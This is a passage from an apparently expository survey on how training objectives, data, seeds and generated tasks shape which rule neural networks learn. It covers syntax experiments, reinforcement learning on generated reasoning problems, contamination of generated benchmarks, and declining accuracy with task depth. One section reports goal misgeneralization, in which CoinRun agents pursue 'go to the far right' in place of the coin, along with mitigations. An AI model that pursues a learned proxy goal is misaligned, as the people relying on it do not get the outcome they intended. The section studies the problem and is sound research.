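The training objective also affects which rule a model tends to learn. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared language modeling with four other objectives, such as predicting only the question. In language modeling, the model learns to predict every token of both the statement and the question. Language modeling averaged 76 percent on the test questions, and the next best objective averaged 60 percent. That gap is small for averages of five runs, and three of the five runs with the next best objective generalized perfectly. The stronger evidence is that only language modeling did well on all five grammatical tasks tested.

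Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a model that has to predict whole sentences needs to track their structure, which then makes the main auxiliary easy to find. This could explain why more prediction would favor moving the main auxiliary, even though moving the first one looks simpler. They compared grammars by simplicity and fit to the data, and transformers tended to generalize by structure on the datasets where a structural grammar scored better.

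In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) changed only the statements that models had to copy. When none of these had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 models moved the first auxiliary. When all of them had one, the models strongly favored the main auxiliary. The copied statements never show how to form a question, so they are consistent with both rules, yet they largely determine which one a model adopts. An experimenter therefore can't attribute the preference to the architecture alone, because it also depends on the generator.

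When the copied statements had fewer than 5 distinct sentence structures, models applied the main-auxiliary rule only to structures they had seen, but with at least 50, they applied it generally. Qin and colleagues also found that the slow switch from one rule to the other occurs only when the training set mixes statements that favor different rules, so the benefit of longer training depends on the data.

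Even the form of the training sentences can determine which rule a network follows. McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU on the ambiguous tense task together with questions that fit only the main-auxiliary rule. The GRU made the verb agree with the subject in 17 percent of tests. When they rewrote the tense sentences to include auxiliaries, as the questions did, the figure rose to 99 percent. They think the network learned subject-verb agreement from the questions, rather than a general lesson about structure.

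*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) applies a similar design to cellular automata. The true rule makes a cell 1 when its neighborhood contains an odd number of 1s, and the training data omit the result for one neighborhood. With three-cell neighborhoods, for example, omitting the result for 111 leaves two rules that fit the training data, one that gives 1 for 111 and one that gives 0. The most similar neighborhoods, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a model that extrapolated from them would get 111 wrong. A two-layer Transformer recovered the missing result with up to 100 percent accuracy, though some versions of the experiment had lower accuracy. This shows that a Transformer can apply a general rule even when similar cases have a different result.

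### Different seeds, different rules

As with COGS, networks with the same architecture and training data can differ widely on OOD tests. The 100 simple recurrent networks with content-based attention differed only in random seed, yet the share of their questions that began with the main auxiliary ranged from 17 to 90 percent.

When Qin and colleagues trained Transformers on mixed statements, accuracy on the test questions often rose and fell during training, while in-distribution accuracy stayed steady. The runs that settled ended at either 0 or 100 percent, and the same mixture sometimes produced both outcomes. An average of 50 percent can therefore come from models that each follow one rule consistently.

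The average of a few runs is unreliable in this situation. If each run is equally likely to end at 0 or 100 percent, the average of 5 runs has a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, compared with 7 for 50 runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses 80 seeds per setting to study how model size and the mix of training sentences change this two-peaked distribution.

Ahuja and colleagues found signs that a single network can contain both rules. They took a partly trained model that moved the main auxiliary in 30 percent of test questions and switched off some of its attention heads, the units that compute attention in each layer. Switching off one set of heads raised the test score to 100 percent, and switching off another lowered it to 0 while the network remained perfect in-distribution. They used 100 test examples to choose which heads to switch off, but the same procedure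 found neither rule in networks with random weights. After they added 10,000 examples that fit only the main-auxiliary rule to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find a part of the model that moved the first auxiliary.

Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow without using the test strings. Some of their bracket models had attention heads that, on ordinary strings, tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These models usually followed the nesting rule on the test. But most of them had a type of head whose tracking seems to hinder this, because models that had it on the test strings followed the nesting rule more often when the experimenters made all attention uniform. The tracking helps predict that a model will follow the nesting rule, even though it doesn't cause the model to do so.

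### A coin at the end of the level

The same design can test which goal an agent has learned. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game that generates each level from a seed. The agent starts at the far left and earns a reward only by reaching the coin at the far right. The rules "get the coin" and "go to the far right" therefore fit the training levels equally well.

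In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin placed at random. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end, but generally ignored the coin. This failure is called goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. An agent that had lost the ability to jump would also miss coins, but that would be a capability failure.

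To tell whether an agent is pursuing some goal or following an arbitrary set of responses, Langosco and colleagues compare how likely its path is under each explanation. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, compared with 0.07 for an agent that got stuck. "Goal" here describes behavior, and the calculation doesn't show that the agent represents a goal internally.

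*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) includes a similar check for small language models with 11.5 million weights. One rule is that "she" should follow a feminine cue. In some prompts a surface cue conflicts with the rule, and in others the two agree. The paper counts a model as having abandoned the rule only if it still handles the prompts where the two agree, because a model that fails those too may have lost the construction altogether.

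Counting coins can mislead about an agent's goal, because an agent may collect a coin by accident as it runs past. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59 percent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 56 percent. The trained agent could have done slightly better only because it was more skilled at avoiding hazards.

More than two goals can fit the training levels. A wall marks the end of each level, so the agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to move right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agents kept going in all 114 cases where they reached it. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, which suggests it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

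In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and were then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training levels fit both "find the line" and "find the yellow thing", so this counts as an error only if the designer wanted the first rule.

### How many disambiguating levels are enough

Some of these preferences are easy to reverse. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But agents trained to find cheese near the corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across a fairly large area, so no fixed amount of variety works in every case.

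*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why training may not rule out the wrong goal when levels that separate it from the right one are rare. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the wrong goal reduces reward, and suppose that total reward in a level ranges from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.01, training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may still produce this agent. If 90 percent of the levels it later faces separate the goals, and it can lose more than 0.5 in each, its average loss can exceed 0.45.

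The theorem shows only that such an outcome is possible, and the 2 percent result shows that training can still favor the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a more reliable method based on regret, the gap between an agent's reward and the best possible reward. An adversary repeatedly chooses the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent's regret is at most 0.01 for every possible choice of levels, it is also at most 0.01 on any later mix of those levels. In their generated grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the wrong goal. The regret-based methods made this less common but did not eliminate it.

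The method works only if the generator can produce levels where the goals require different behavior and the reward is correct in those levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous when two objectives have exactly the same best policies under every training distribution. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue either objective elsewhere, and generating more levels of the same kind can't reveal which one it learned.

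## Reinforcement learning on generated tasks

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve problems. The model is the agent, and each token it writes is an action. The model's policy, or rule for choosing actions, is its probabilities for the next token. In the simplest setup, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Generators are well suited to reinforcement learning because they can produce fresh problems with adjustable depth and answers that can be checked exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that good mathematics and programming problems are expensive to write and give little control over the number of reasoning steps.

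### What a model can learn from its own attempts

Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO or a close variant. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem.

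Since the method can only reinforce correct answers that the model already writes occasionally, it may make a model more reliable without adding any ability. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of its attempts already has a pass@128 of 99.9 percent, so training could raise its pass@1 to 90 percent and hardly change its pass@128. A large gain in pass@128 requires success on problems that the model almost never solved before. Such a gain doesn't prove that the ability was absent before training, because a rise in pass@1 from 0.01 percent to 1 percent is enough to raise pass@128 from about 1 percent to 72 percent.

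### Problems just beyond the pretraining range

Studies of released models reach different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning adds ability. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) attribute much of the disagreement to unknown pretraining data. They therefore trained models with 100 million weights from scratch and generated separate data for each stage of training.

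Each problem starts as a dependency graph, like the one behind the word problem about apples, and its depth is the number of arithmetic operations. The generator can render a graph as a story about animals in zoos, schools in different cities or a film festival. A program checks every step of the model's written solution against the graph, including the value of each quantity and which other quantities it depends on. A solution counts as correct only if all the steps and the final answer are right, which excludes lucky guesses.

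Zhang and colleagues first trained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning with about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges. One lay within the pretraining range, and the others were 9 to 12, 11 to 14 and 17 to 20 operations.

Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with 2 to 10 operations, regardless of the range of operations in the training problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved. The largest reported gain was 42 percent. Rewards stopped rising early when the training problems were too easy or had 17 to 20 operations. In the harder range, there were probably too few successes to reinforce.

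Pretraining contained no problems with 11 to 14 operations, but the reinforcement learning data did, so by the end of training a test in that range is in-distribution. Only the problems with 15 to 20 operations are a support shift from all the training data, so only the improvement there is evidence that the model learned to reason further than its training required. Zhao and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from DataAlchemy, but their models had trained on only one number of steps, while these had trained on nine different numbers even before reinforcement learning.

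The gain also depends on what the model has already learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining problems near the top of the 2-to-10-operation range, then trained every model with reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Reinforcement learning helped most when that share was about 20 percent, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It helped less when pretraining had thoroughly covered the problems near the top of that range.

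Another way to prepare a model is mid-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in worked solutions, mostly with 11 to 14 operations, before reinforcement learning begins. A fair comparison gives both methods the same amount of computation. Next-token training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Reinforcement learning takes about 10, because the model also has to generate the token (2) and compare its probability with the probability from a reference copy of the model (2). With six attempts of 2,048 tokens each, one problem therefore takes as much computation as 20,480 tokens of next-token training.

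Pass@1 was highest when 80 percent of the computation went to mid-training for problems with 11 to 14 operations, and to reinforcement learning for those with 15 to 20. With more computation, reinforcement learning alone gave the best pass@128 on the deepest problems, so mid-training seems to have helped the model solve such problems more reliably without enabling it to solve more of them.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding correct intermediate steps, which raised pass@1 on the deepest problems by 4 to 5 percent compared with rewarding only the final answer. Some gain is unsurprising because the test also required every step to be correct.

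### Keeping the problems at the edge of ability

Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that a model fails at first but solves within k attempts. As the model improves, any fixed set of these problems eventually becomes too easy. *Frontier Learning* presents a method that searches a generator's settings during training for levels of the right difficulty. One of its examples is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A Countdown level specifies how many numbers are given, the ranges of the numbers and the target, and the permitted operations.

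For a problem that the model solves in s of n attempts, the method defines regret as

regret = 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s = 0.

As in the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, regret is the gap between the reward and the best possible one, but here a single success counts as proof that a perfect score is possible. So with eight attempts, regret is 7/8 after one success, 1/2 after four, and 0 after none or eight. The program keeps a list of levels and samples those with high average regret more often. It also changes their settings slightly to find similar levels and tries some levels at random.

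The paper reports that its method produced larger gains across five tasks and three model families than training on fixed problem sets did. On the DICE task, the method reached 71.8, compared with 33.3 for the baselines, which had stopped improving earlier.

The tests used levels held out of training, but a new level is not necessarily a support shift. A Countdown problem with four numbers between 1 and 10 could also come from a level that draws four numbers between 1 and 100. The method also searches the whole range of settings, so many test levels probably resemble training levels. The results therefore show that a model can master more of one generator, but they give little evidence about its performance on problems outside it.

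The method may also work poorly when answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random gets at least one of eight attempts right 90 percent of the time. Its average regret is about 0.65, which is higher than for a problem it solves half the time without guessing.

### Familiar reasoning in an unfamiliar context

An experimenter can also hold out a combination of depth and context. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and school problems with only two. A model could learn long calculations from the zoo problems and school vocabulary from the school problems, but the pretraining data contained no long calculations about schools. These missing problems play the same role as "jump twice" in the 90 commands.

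The table gives the results of these experiments and of one in which pretraining included school problems of every depth. The other problems in each stage were about zoos.

| School problems in pretraining | School problems in reinforcement learning | Result on school problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, two operations | none | little transfer |
| 1%, two operations | 10%, 2 to 20 operations | pass@128 up by over 76 points |
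| 1%, two operations | 50%, 2 to 20 operations | success even at 20 operations |
| 0 or 0.1%, two operations | 50%, 2 to 20 operations | failure |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | none | substantial transfer |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can generalize to a new context if at least 1 percent of the pretraining data comes from it. But in the successful experiments, one of the training stages contained deep school problems. The first row is the only test of deep school problems that were missing from both stages, and the model mostly failed it. The last row is a density shift, because school problems of every depth were present in training but rare.

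The results are better evidence about what a model needs before it can learn from reinforcement learning. Without enough exposure to school problems in pretraining, rewards never rose, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems were about schools. In this setup, the required exposure is between 0.1 and 1 percent of the pretraining data. One percent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, and the experiments don't show whether the share or the absolute amount matters.

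Zhang and colleagues also found that correct solutions to deeper school problems were less similar in structure to zoo problems, which they interpret as a sign of new reasoning patterns. This is weak evidence, because the checker accepts a solution only if it contains the steps in the problem's graph. Deeper problems have more possible graphs, so their correct solutions would tend to be less similar to zoo problems even without new reasoning patterns.

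### Practicing operations one at a time or in sequence

Rewarding a model for single skills is often easier than rewarding it for long tasks, but a model that learns the skills separately may not be able to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with data structures, which are ways of storing information that support operations such as inserting and deleting. For example, the model might be given the list [7, 4, 9] and have to insert 2 at position 1, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 2, counting positions from 0. The list becomes [7, 2, 4, 9], then [2, 4, 9], then [2, 4, 5, 9].

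One version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a released model with 4 billion weights, was trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Both trained for the same number of steps and earned a reward only for a correct final state. Problem lengths were 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in the tests. Length is the number of operations in a sequence, or the size of the starting data for a single operation.

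Training on sequences of operations improved the model's performance on both sequences and single operations, while training on single operations had little effect on sequences. The difference was greater when sequences mixed insertions with deletions, and greatest for segment trees, where a model has to calculate results for separate parts of a list and then combine them. After training on single operations, the model's accuracy on segment trees quickly fell to near zero as problems got longer. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in models trained from scratch, which could handle new chains of functions only after training on some chains.

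Part of the difficulty is that errors accumulate. If a model performs each operation correctly 99 percent of the time, it completes 30 in a row only 74 percent of the time. Single-operation training may also leave out situations that arise in the middle of a sequence. He and colleagues combine the two problems in a bound,

chance of failing a sequence ≤ C · ε,

where ε is the error rate on single operations and C measures how well single-operation training covers the situations in a sequence. With perfect coverage, C equals the number of operations, so an error rate of 1 percent limits the chance of failure on 30 operations to 30 percent. If some situation is ten times as common in the sequences as in single-operation training, C is at least 300 and the bound guarantees nothing. This shows why a low error rate on single operations is not enough to ensure success on sequences.

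Every test sequence was a support shift for the version of the model trained on single operations. For the version trained on sequences, those with 5 to 10 operations were in-distribution and only longer ones were a support shift, so its lead on short sequences is unsurprising. Its lead on longer ones is better evidence of generalization, although its accuracy also fell as length increased.

The benefits were modest on tasks that required new skills, such as organizing data with several dimensions. A small experiment with function calls, which let a model operate other software, suggests that the pattern extends beyond data structures. Training on requests that needed one call did not generalize well to requests that needed several, while training on the latter worked well for both.

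### The cost of deeper proofs

Wang and colleagues used their proof generator, ScaleLogic, to measure how much reinforcement learning a model needs as proofs get deeper. Each problem listed four candidate conclusions, only one of which could be proved, so a model that guesses scores 25 percent on average.

In the richer logics, the generator must take extra steps to keep each problem solvable. For example, if every toma is either a blick or a wug, knowing that Alice is a toma doesn't prove that she is a blick. The generator adds either a fact that rules out "wug" or a rule that leads from "wug" to the same later conclusion as "blick". In the logic with "for all", a rule can apply to anyone, and the model may have to use it for two different people. Wang and colleagues ran a separate theorem prover on 1,000 problems from every configuration and found no wrong answers.

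For each maximum depth D, they trained Qwen3-4B on problems with depths from 1 to D. They counted the training steps, T, that it took to reach 90 percent accuracy on new problems from the same configuration. The results closely fit a power law,

T = a · D^γ,

where a is a constant and the exponent γ depends on the logic. Doubling D multiplies T by 2^γ.

| Logic | Exponent γ | Cost of doubling D |
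|---|---|---|
| If-then rules only | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| with "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| with "not" as well | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| with "or" as well | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| with "for all" as well | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

These figures understate the growth in computation, because deeper problems also have longer prompts and tend to need longer answers. Doubling D multiplies the number of arithmetic operations by about 2.7 in the simplest logic and 8.7 in the richest.

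Longer prompts don't explain the differences between logics. The model needed only 80 training steps to learn if-then problems with a maximum depth of 96, although their prompts were about 3,000 tokens long. It needed 98 steps for problems with "for all" and a maximum depth of 8, whose prompts averaged 744 tokens. When Wang and colleagues added empty phrases such as "and True" and "or False" to the if-then rules, the exponent stayed close to 1. The richer logics therefore seem to need more training because of the reasoning they require, not their wording.

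The power law may not hold far beyond the depths tested. For the richest logic, Wang and colleagues tested only depths from 4 to 14, less than two doublings, and they present the law as a description of that range.

The order of training problems also changes the exponent. In the logic with "and", training on all depths from the start gave an exponent of 1.70, which means that doubling D takes 3.2 times as much training. Starting with shallow problems and adding deeper ones whenever accuracy reached 70 percent lowered the exponent to 1.33 (2.5 times as much training), while training only on problems of depth D raised it to 2.36 (5.1 times as much). This agrees with the evidence from the other generators that models learn best from problems they can sometimes solve.

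All of these figures are for the training needed to reach 90 percent accuracy in-distribution. Wang and colleagues also tested a support shift by giving models deeper proofs than any in training. In the richest logic, accuracy was still 40 percent at depth 28, twice the greatest training depth. The models trained to depths 12 and 14 fell to chance at about three times their training depth. Training on deeper proofs increased the depth a model could handle roughly in proportion, so doubling that depth in this logic would take about six times as many training steps if the power law continued to hold.

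### From invented words to mathematics contests

ScaleLogic problems use random five-letter words, but training on them improved Qwen3-4B's scores on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. Training on the richest logic raised the average from 49.39 to 60.05 percent, while training on if-then rules alone never raised it above 52 percent. When Wang and colleagues compared the logics after about 100 training steps each, the gains ranged from 2.32 points for the simplest to 6.33 for the richest, so longer training doesn't fully explain the difference.

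Scores rose on all eight benchmarks, but more than half of the average gain came from three mathematics contests with 100 problems in total. On one of these, AIME 2024, the score doubled from 21.67 to 43.75 percent. The score on Minerva, another set of mathematics problems, rose by only 3.49 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether any kind of training on this data would have helped. When they trained the model to imitate correct written proofs, it solved 97.30 percent of new logic problems, but its benchmark average dropped to 24.08 percent. Random rewards lowered the average slightly, and rewards for the right answer format left it almost unchanged. The gain therefore depended on rewarding correct answers. He and colleagues likewise found that imitation worked well on problems of familiar length but failed on longer ones, where reinforcement learning did better.

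The model may have improved mainly because it learned to write longer solutions. Wang and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-4B that doesn't produce an extended chain of thought by default, and in one run the average length of its answers to logic problems grew from 1,700 to 5,600 tokens. The controls with random and format rewards can't rule this out, because they made answers shorter. Comparing the trained model with the version of Qwen3-4B that does reason at length would help to separate the effect of better logic from that of longer reasoning.

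A different generator produced much of the same gain. Training on its puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, raised the benchmark average to 54.10 percent after 105 steps, compared with 55.72 percent after 98 steps of training on ScaleLogic.

The benchmarks come from outside ScaleLogic, so they don't test the same generator at a new setting. The gain can't be classified as success under a support shift either, because the experimenters don't know how much similar mathematics Qwen3 saw in its earlier training. The evidence that the model gained new abilities is mixed. The share of AIME 2024 problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 40 to 67 percent, which suggests that the model did more than become more reliable. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that share fell from 76 to 72 percent even though average accuracy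 improved.

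## Generated tests for released models

The ScaleLogic experiments started from Qwen3-4B, a model already trained on data that nobody outside its developer can fully inspect. Anyone who tests a released model with a generator has the same problem, so they usually can't tell whether the test is in-distribution.

A generator can still rule out memorization of the test problem as an explanation for a high score if it creates a long enough random problem on the day of the test. However, the model's training data may have included thousands of similar problems.

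### New problems from a familiar generator

Contamination by instance means that the test question, or a rewording of it, was in the training data, like the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data. Contamination by generator means that the model was trained on other problems from the same program, or from one with the same templates. If a developer trains a model on a million Countdown puzzles and a tester then generates 500 new ones, the test is still in-distribution, even if none of the 500 occurred in training.

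This is a practical concern because researchers use the same public suites for training and testing. Wang and colleagues list REASONING GYM, the library by Stojanovski and colleagues, among the suites for post-training, the training that follows pretraining. *Frontier Learning* cites the same library as a source of tasks, reports training models directly on generators, and describes generated data as increasingly common in post-training. Developers of closed models seldom disclose which generators they used, so a tester usually can't tell which scores to distrust.

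Two of the models Wang and colleagues trained on ScaleLogic show how misleading such a score can be. One learned by imitating correct proofs and the other by reinforcement learning. The table gives their accuracy on new ScaleLogic problems and on two sets of logic puzzles from other sources.

| Qwen3-4B | New ScaleLogic problems | BBH logical deduction | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% | 85% | 65% |
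| After imitation | 97% | 36% | 4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 93% | 75% |

On new ScaleLogic problems, both trained models appear to reason very well, and the one trained by imitation appears slightly better. On the other puzzles, the imitation-trained model does far worse than the model it started from. Some of that drop is probably because it fails to give a usable answer, not because it has lost logical ability. It scored 9 percent on GPQA-Diamond, where each question has four options and guessing would score 25 percent.

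A tester can reduce the risk by writing a new generator and keeping it private, although it may still resemble a public one. Alternatively, the tester can compare two generated tests that differ in one known respect, such as the numbers, the depth or the combination of skills.

### New names and numbers

The smallest change to a question keeps its structure and resamples its names and numbers. GSM-Symbolic (2024) does this for school-level word problems. For example, "Ana has 3 apples and Ben has twice as many" might become "Omar has 14 stamps and Lea has twice as many". A model that had memorized the original answers should do worse on the new versions, and GSM-Symbolic reported that the models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed.

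Besides memorization, such a drop could come from larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, or from an original score that was lucky. If a model gets 90 of 100 original questions right, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 points either way, so a score of 86 percent on the new versions is weak evidence of a real difference. Generating 50 new versions of every question makes the new score more precise but not the original score, which is still based on only 100 questions.

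A steady score doesn't prove much either, because a model that had trained on thousands of questions from the same template would also pass. This is contamination by generator again. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also criticizes a similar dataset, GSM-PLUS, because changing the numbers often leaves the solution path unchanged. OMEGA's own generators vary settings that force a different solution.

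### Why accuracy falls with depth

Many generated tests keep the task the same and increase the number of steps. Accuracy nearly always falls, and it is tempting to conclude that beyond some depth the model no longer knows the method. But even a model that knows the method makes occasional errors, and these accumulate, as in the sequences of data-structure operations. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the model can't recover from a mistake, it completes N steps with probability pᴺ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is

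0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time fails almost two-thirds of 100-step problems, even though it is as reliable at the last step as at the first. Small differences in per-step reliability have large effects. Accuracy drops to 50 percent after 69 steps if each step is 99 percent reliable, and after 693 steps if each is 99.9 percent reliable.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar et al., 2026) fits this formula to three generated tasks with 5 to 50 steps. In the first, the model applies rotations, shifts and swaps to a 3 × 3 grid. In the second, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits. In the third, it is told of alliances and rivalries among ten agents one at a time and must work out what each implies for the other agents. Five models attempted 40 problems per task at each number of steps. The models date from 2024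 or early 2025, and none is a reasoning model, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

The strongest model overall was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The table compares its accuracy with the formula's prediction.

| Task | Fitted p | 10 steps, formula | 10 steps, observed | 50 steps, formula | 50 steps, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
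| Variables | 0.987 | 88% | 90% | 52% | 55% |
| Grid | 0.929 | 48% | 25% | 3% | 10% |
| Alliances | 0.863 | 23% | 5% | under 0.1% | 5% |

The formula fits the variables task well. On the other two tasks, accuracy falls faster than predicted and then levels off. Chapra and colleagues report that the formula explains over 90 percent of the variation on the grid and variables tasks, but Claude's grid scores don't fit it nearly that closely. They also estimate that Claude's accuracy on alliances falls to 50 percent at 4.7 steps. That is fewer steps than in any problem they tested, and at 5 steps Claude scored 35 percent.

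If accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts, as the paper expects, it is probably because some problems have harder steps than others. Models fail the harder problems early, which lowers average accuracy quickly, and the easier problems keep it from reaching zero. The paper's explanation is that one mistake leads to others, but this can't be the reason because a trial has already failed after its first mistake.

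Lucky answers also raise the scores at large depths. On the alliances task, 56 percent of Claude's correct answers followed written steps that had already gone wrong, compared with 8 percent on the variables task. (The paper's stated definition of a correct trial requires every step to match, which is hard to reconcile with this count.)

Prompt wording also affected the score. At 15 steps, Claude solved none of 20 alliance problems, and telling it to restate every relationship after each step didn't help. Labeling each agent's position with a marker raised the score to 4 out of 20. Chapra and colleagues suspect that the architecture limits the score, but say they can't explain why the markers helped.

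### Errors that build up together

Steps need not fail independently. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that a model's attention is always slightly off, that these small errors add up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Because the same flaw affects every step, the errors are correlated. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

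accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r · c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Accuracy stays close to 100 percent for short tasks and then drops much more abruptly than pᴺ.

The tests covered eight tasks, including list reversal and arithmetic, and used about 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1). The formula usually fitted well, unlike the formula for independent errors. On one task, however, the main formula failed completely until that task was modified. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. It does show that a sudden drop can come from gradually accumulating errors.

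### How many problems per depth

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested six released models on ScaleLogic's richest logic, with 30 problems at every even depth from 4 to 32. By depth 8, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1, tested without extended reasoning, was close to that level by depth 20. The four reasoning models (GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B) stayed above chance to greater depths, but their accuracy declined markedly beyond depth 12. Only Qwen3.5 is reported as still above chance at depth 32.

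Thirty problems give a rough estimate at any single depth. The 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n problems is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n),

which for p = 0.5 and n = 30 is 0.18, or 18 points either way. A model that can solve half of all such problems could easily get anywhere from 10 to 20 of the 30 right. A drop from 60 to 45 percent between neighboring depths may therefore be chance, and a model that only guesses will get at least 12 of 30 right about once in 20 tests. The overall decline is much better supported because it appears across 15 depths and six models, but the exact depth at which a model "fails" is not. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 384 problems per depth. The generator can write these at almost no cost, so the expense lies in running the models.

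Contamination by generator can also distort comparisons between models. Of the six released models, only Qwen3.5, with 397 billion weights, matched the 40 percent that Qwen3-4B reached at depth 28 after reinforcement learning on ScaleLogic. A tester who didn't know about the smaller model's training could easily have concluded that it reasoned as well as a model 100 times its size.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

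In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported the best-known test of this kind, which gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to trade places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

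Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. As the puzzles approached the size at which reasoning models failed, those models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had tokens left. The researchers concluded that reasoning models don't develop general problem-solving skills for planning.

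In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) argues that models may stop because a full list of moves is too long. Some models wrote that they were cutting the answer short. At about 10 tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi takes roughly 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and 82,000 with 13, while the limit in the experiment was 64,000. Lawsen also objects that models got zero on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. When he asked instead for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several of the models wrote one correctly, though he ran only a few trials.

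The objection about River Crossing was right, and the revised paper drops those instances, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the main result holds without them. Models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, well within the token limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. With 8 disks, the first illegal move typically came about 40 moves into a 255-move solution. On River Crossing, models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), another Tower of Hanoi study, reports no truncated answers.

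If a model's first mistake comes early, the token limit did not cause it, but accumulating errors might have. The table shows what the two formulas predict for larger puzzles if a model solves the five-disk puzzle 95 percent of the time. The predictions use q = 2 in the formula by Raju and Netrapalli and the number of moves as the task length.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Errors that build up together |
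|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
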